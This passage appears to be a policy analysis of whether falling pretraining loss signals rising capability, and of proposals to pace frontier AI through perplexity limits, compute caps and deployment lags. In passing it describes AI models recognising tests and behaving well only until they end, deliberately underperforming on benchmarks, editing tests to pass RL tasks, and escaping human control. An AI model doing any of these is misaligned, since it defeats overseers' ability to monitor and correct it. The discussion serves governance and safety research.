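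The claim that this happened "at scale" has less support. Joint training did help in the largest experiment here that compared it with separate training, which used a 30-billion-parameter model. For images, the comparisons with text-only training used much smaller models. *Beyond Language Modeling* estimates that the amount of visual data a model needs, relative to text, grows 14-fold between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, and 51-fold between 1 billion and a trillion. If so, large models may have gained little from images partly because they saw too few.

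Weak transfer to text would be a poor example of Goodhart's law even if it persists in larger models, because none of these experiments found that better image prediction first improved reasoning in text and then stopped doing so. The link was weak in small models too. Lower text loss, by contrast, has accompanied better problem-solving across a wide range of models. Weers and colleagues did find a benefit that vanished with scale, but it was in recognizing objects in pictures.

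Training on text may help with images more than training on images helps with text. A possible explanation is that people write about shapes, causes, quantities and plans, so learning about these helps a model predict their writing, whereas most photographs contain no arguments. The result with repeated letters makes this explanation less certain, but that result doesn't explain why more text improved answers to questions about science and charts.

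The precedent from images is more worrying for transfer between different kinds of text. Aghajanyan and colleagues treat two datasets as separate modalities if a model trained on one has more than three times the perplexity on the other, and they count code and ordinary text as separate. The image experiments show that transfer can be strong in one direction and nearly absent in the other, so the falling loss of OpenAI's models on code could be a poor guide to their ability at other work.

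## What the answer means for catastrophic risk and for limits on loss

The size of the gap matters most for abilities that could do enormous harm, such as shutting down a country's power grid, helping someone make a pandemic virus, or escaping human control. Kaplan is particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human oversight, and those successors do the same.

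### If the gap stays small

If each further fall in loss adds about as much ability as earlier falls did, developers could create dangerous systems just by training better base models. They might also have little time to prepare. OpenAI's log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, compared with nearly three years at the earlier rate. If OpenAI was only catching up in 2026, as gw suspects, the time needed may be somewhere between the two.

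Developers could infer from falling loss that new abilities were coming, but not which ones. Pachocki says he doesn't know which abilities will appear at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A company could spend months preparing for a model that was better at hacking, then find that the main advance was in virology.

Pachocki also expects oversight to get harder over the same range. He thinks today's main methods of checking whether a model does what its developers intend will work less well, and models will more often recognise when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. Lower loss could therefore make a model more capable and its behaviour harder to check.

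Developers could at least anticipate the change, because they can estimate a model's loss before paying for the full training run. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

### If the gap widens

If the gap widens, larger pretraining runs will add less ability, and progress will depend more on reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and new methods. Progress might then be slower but would be harder to monitor. A large pretraining run needs an enormous amount of compute, whereas anyone with access to a base model can try a new post-training method on it.

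Laws that use the scale of pretraining to identify dangerous models would also work less well. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned of this when progress in pretraining seemed to be stalling. Loss has fallen since then, which is evidence against a stall, but this doesn't weaken the warning, because models have also gained a great deal of ability from other methods. Epoch AI, in a post written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, estimates that pretraining took 90–99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Pretraining compute was a reasonable proxy for ability then, but it has become a steadily worse one.

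A wide gap would not make models safe, because some harmful skills don't require general ability. To break into a web server, a model has to read code and try inputs until one works, but it doesn't have to be able to run a business or settle an argument. Lorica notes that advances in cybersecurity have so far accompanied lower loss, but they could continue without it. A computer can check whether an attack succeeded, so developers can use reinforcement learning to strengthen the skill without a human judge.

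Attackers can also tolerate a high rate of failure. If a model finds a usable flaw in one attempt out of 1,000, an attacker who runs it 5,000 times has about a 99% chance of finding at least one. A model too unreliable to trust with a company's accounts could therefore still be a serious security threat.

Other catastrophes probably require more general ability. An AI system trying to escape human control might have to deal with people, institutions and setbacks unlike anything in its training, and a wide gap would make that harder. Making a biological weapon involves laboratory work, which a model can't practise millions of times on a computer. So a wide gap would reduce some risks much more than others.

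Recursive self-improvement is harder to classify. Much of AI research can be scored, since a model can change a training method, run a small experiment and check whether the loss fell. An AI system that was very good at this and mediocre at most other things might still discover methods that raised its other abilities to the same level.

### Pachocki's proposed limits

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace the frontier of automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI systems above a given level of capability.

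Pachocki published OpenAI's losses partly to provide a measure for this purpose. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Pachocki wants "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One example he gives is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Developers would then agree on a further limit. He also wants shared rules for evaluating the models and for attacking their safety cases (the arguments that a system is safe enough to use), and he wants these rules ready by the time anyone first uses the models.

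Pachocki thinks a measure based on perplexity would work no matter how much of the development AI systems did themselves. By contrast, a limit on something like the number of researchers would have little effect once AI did most of the research.

The idea had early support. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called common limits "very wise", and Cotra, who considers perplexity a natural measure to set limits on. But Pachocki did not propose an exact limit or say who would enforce one.

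The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published the most detailed assessment, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). It lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself recognises: losses are hard to compare between companies, developers can't tell from a level of loss what to test for, the measure misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go.

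Comparing losses between companies is probably the easiest problem to solve. David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models have the same total surprisal on a passage, 900 nats, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. Their losses are 0.90 and 0.72 nats per token, so a rule against losses below 0.75 would stop only the second model, although both predict the passage equally well. Dividing total surprisal by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference. OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments were not hard, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create one test text for every company.

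### What a limit on loss would miss

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and wants to work on shared measures, but he sees three drawbacks, one of which is that a limit on loss ignores reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. A very low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a model with a high loss may still be dangerous.

Another drawback is that the limit could make companies rely more on reinforcement learning. Faisal says the likely result is smaller pretrained models with heavier post-training. Kaplan thinks this could make models more likely to act against people's intentions. For example, if a programming task rewards a model for passing tests, the model may learn to edit the tests. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has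 evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

How much this matters depends on whether reinforcement learning can keep adding ability to the same base model. In the chess experiments, models with less pretraining gained less from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would slow progress in post-training too. But Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could then probably build more capable systems without breaking the limit. They conclude that a lasting slowdown would have to restrict more than perplexity.

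### Raising ability without lowering measured loss

Kaplan's remaining drawback is that companies could easily evade the limit by changing their training so that the measured loss got worse but the model did not. Companies usually want loss to fall, but under a limit they would want ability to rise without loss falling. They could push measured loss as high as they liked, since the entropy floor only restricts how far it can fall. Pretraining has so far had no adversary trying to manipulate the loss, and a limit would give companies a reason to become one.

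Larsen and colleagues give the crude example of a company that trains a model never to write the letter Z. The model would still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give that letter zero probability. A milder version would be enough to evade a limit on loss. If one token in 500 contains a Z and the model has a surprisal of 50 bits on each of those, its average loss rises by about 0.1 bits, or 0.07 nats, per token. That is half of OpenAI's fall from 0.90 to 0.76.

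An auditor would notice this trick at once, but other changes are harder to judge. A company might train a model to predict several tokens ahead, or train it on text that worsens its perplexity in a way that is hard to undo. Larsen and colleagues admit that what counts as gaming may be unclear. In the small experiments described earlier, stronger weight decay and more educational training text both improved results on tasks without lowering the measured loss. A company could adopt either for good technical reasons, and a limit on loss would give it another reason to look for more such changes.

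The choice of test text would also matter. If the limit applied to loss on newspaper articles, a company could raise its model's loss by removing most newspapers from the training data, and the model would lose little ability in mathematics or programming. Leaked test text, the usual worry, would have the opposite effect, making a model that had memorised it look closer to the limit than it really was.

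People who favor pacing disagree about how serious the problem is. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman writes that it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that a company could do this on purpose for a particular text, but thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures. Both can be right, because other measures have the same weakness. A company under a limit on benchmark scores, for example, would want its models to score badly, and a model that recognised the test might do so deliberately.

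Larsen and colleagues would rely on technical auditors who could read a company's training algorithms and data. The auditors could also train each model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. A model that had only learned to avoid the letter Z would probably recover quickly, and its loss would then show how well it could predict text. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch the worst gaming and developers to improve the standard over time. Pachocki's reference to "other measurements" leaves room for such changes, and he also asks for shared standards of transparency.

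### Progress that builds up behind a limit

Even an honest company could keep improving its training methods while the limit was in force. If methods became five times as efficient during a year-long limit, then once it ended, a training run of the old size would achieve as much as a run five times larger would have before. Much of the progress the limit had prevented could arrive at once. Another company or country could also steal the improved methods and use them immediately. Larsen and colleagues call this stored progress an overhang, and Lorica reports that Anthropic raised a similar objection.

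Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, even as a simple promise not to train models with lower perplexity for the next few months. An overhang does net harm only if progress later speeds up enough to outweigh the time gained earlier, and companies could lift the limit gradually or not at all. They expect an imperfect standard to make other restrictions easier to add, and they would like one of these to cover improvements in pretraining algorithms. Overall, they think a limit on perplexity would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing.

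Stein-Perlman is more critical. He thinks limits on what models companies may create are a bad way to slow progress, because the companies' knowledge of how to build such models keeps growing. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that resuming is safe. If he is right, Pachocki's milestone would be hard to define, because developing a better monitor would not prove that it was good enough.

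### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring ability after all training would count gains from reinforcement learning, so a company could not avoid the limit by moving its effort there. Tests of evasion are more relevant to Pachocki's milestone than loss is, because they measure whether people can still detect what a model is doing.

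Kaplan also links these measures to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under the proposal, a company that trains a model that advances the frontier would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. This would slow recursive self-improvement by delaying each model's contribution to the next. According to Faisal, in late November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of similar concerns.

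These measures also have weaknesses. A limit on a score is of little use if the score has little room to rise, and Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Developers also learn a model's pretraining loss before they learn its score after reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss could stop a project earlier.

Outsiders would need access to models that companies have not released. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would check its figures for AI's share of research, oversight of its AI agents, and compute use.

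Even when evaluators have access, the public may not be able to check their findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping competitors, which is reasonable if the aim is to slow frontier AI development. But with such redactions, other companies would have to trust the evaluators about whether a rival was keeping its promise.

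### Limits on compute for research

The AI Futures Project would prefer to restrict how companies use their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute, have independent auditors verify the figures, and then move compute away from research that makes AI more capable. In the paper's example, such research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

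They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself) by a year. They think a year's delay probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use the year to set up something more durable.

Such a cap would work whether or not the gap widened, because it would cover experiments in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. It would also reduce the overhang of new methods, since companies need compute to develop and test them. But companies would still have the chips and could quickly move them back to research if the cap ended.

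The main alternative to a compute cap is a deployment lag, which would require companies to use older models for AI research, as Amodei's proposal does for a limited time. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo think caps are about as good as lags or slightly better, but would ideally combine the two. The cap would slow progress immediately, and the lag would have longer-term benefits.

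Compute caps also give companies a reason to manipulate the measure by relabelling their work. For example, a company might describe an experiment on better reasoning as safety research. In the fuller version of the proposal, also called *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic disclosure method could not withstand such pressure, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

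Auditors would still need a definition of the work that the cap covers. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. Companies would then gain nothing by relabelling their work, but they could not use the remaining compute for safety research or for serving the public. Westover and Sheffield therefore accept a less precise boundary, and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than exempt work that speeds up AI.
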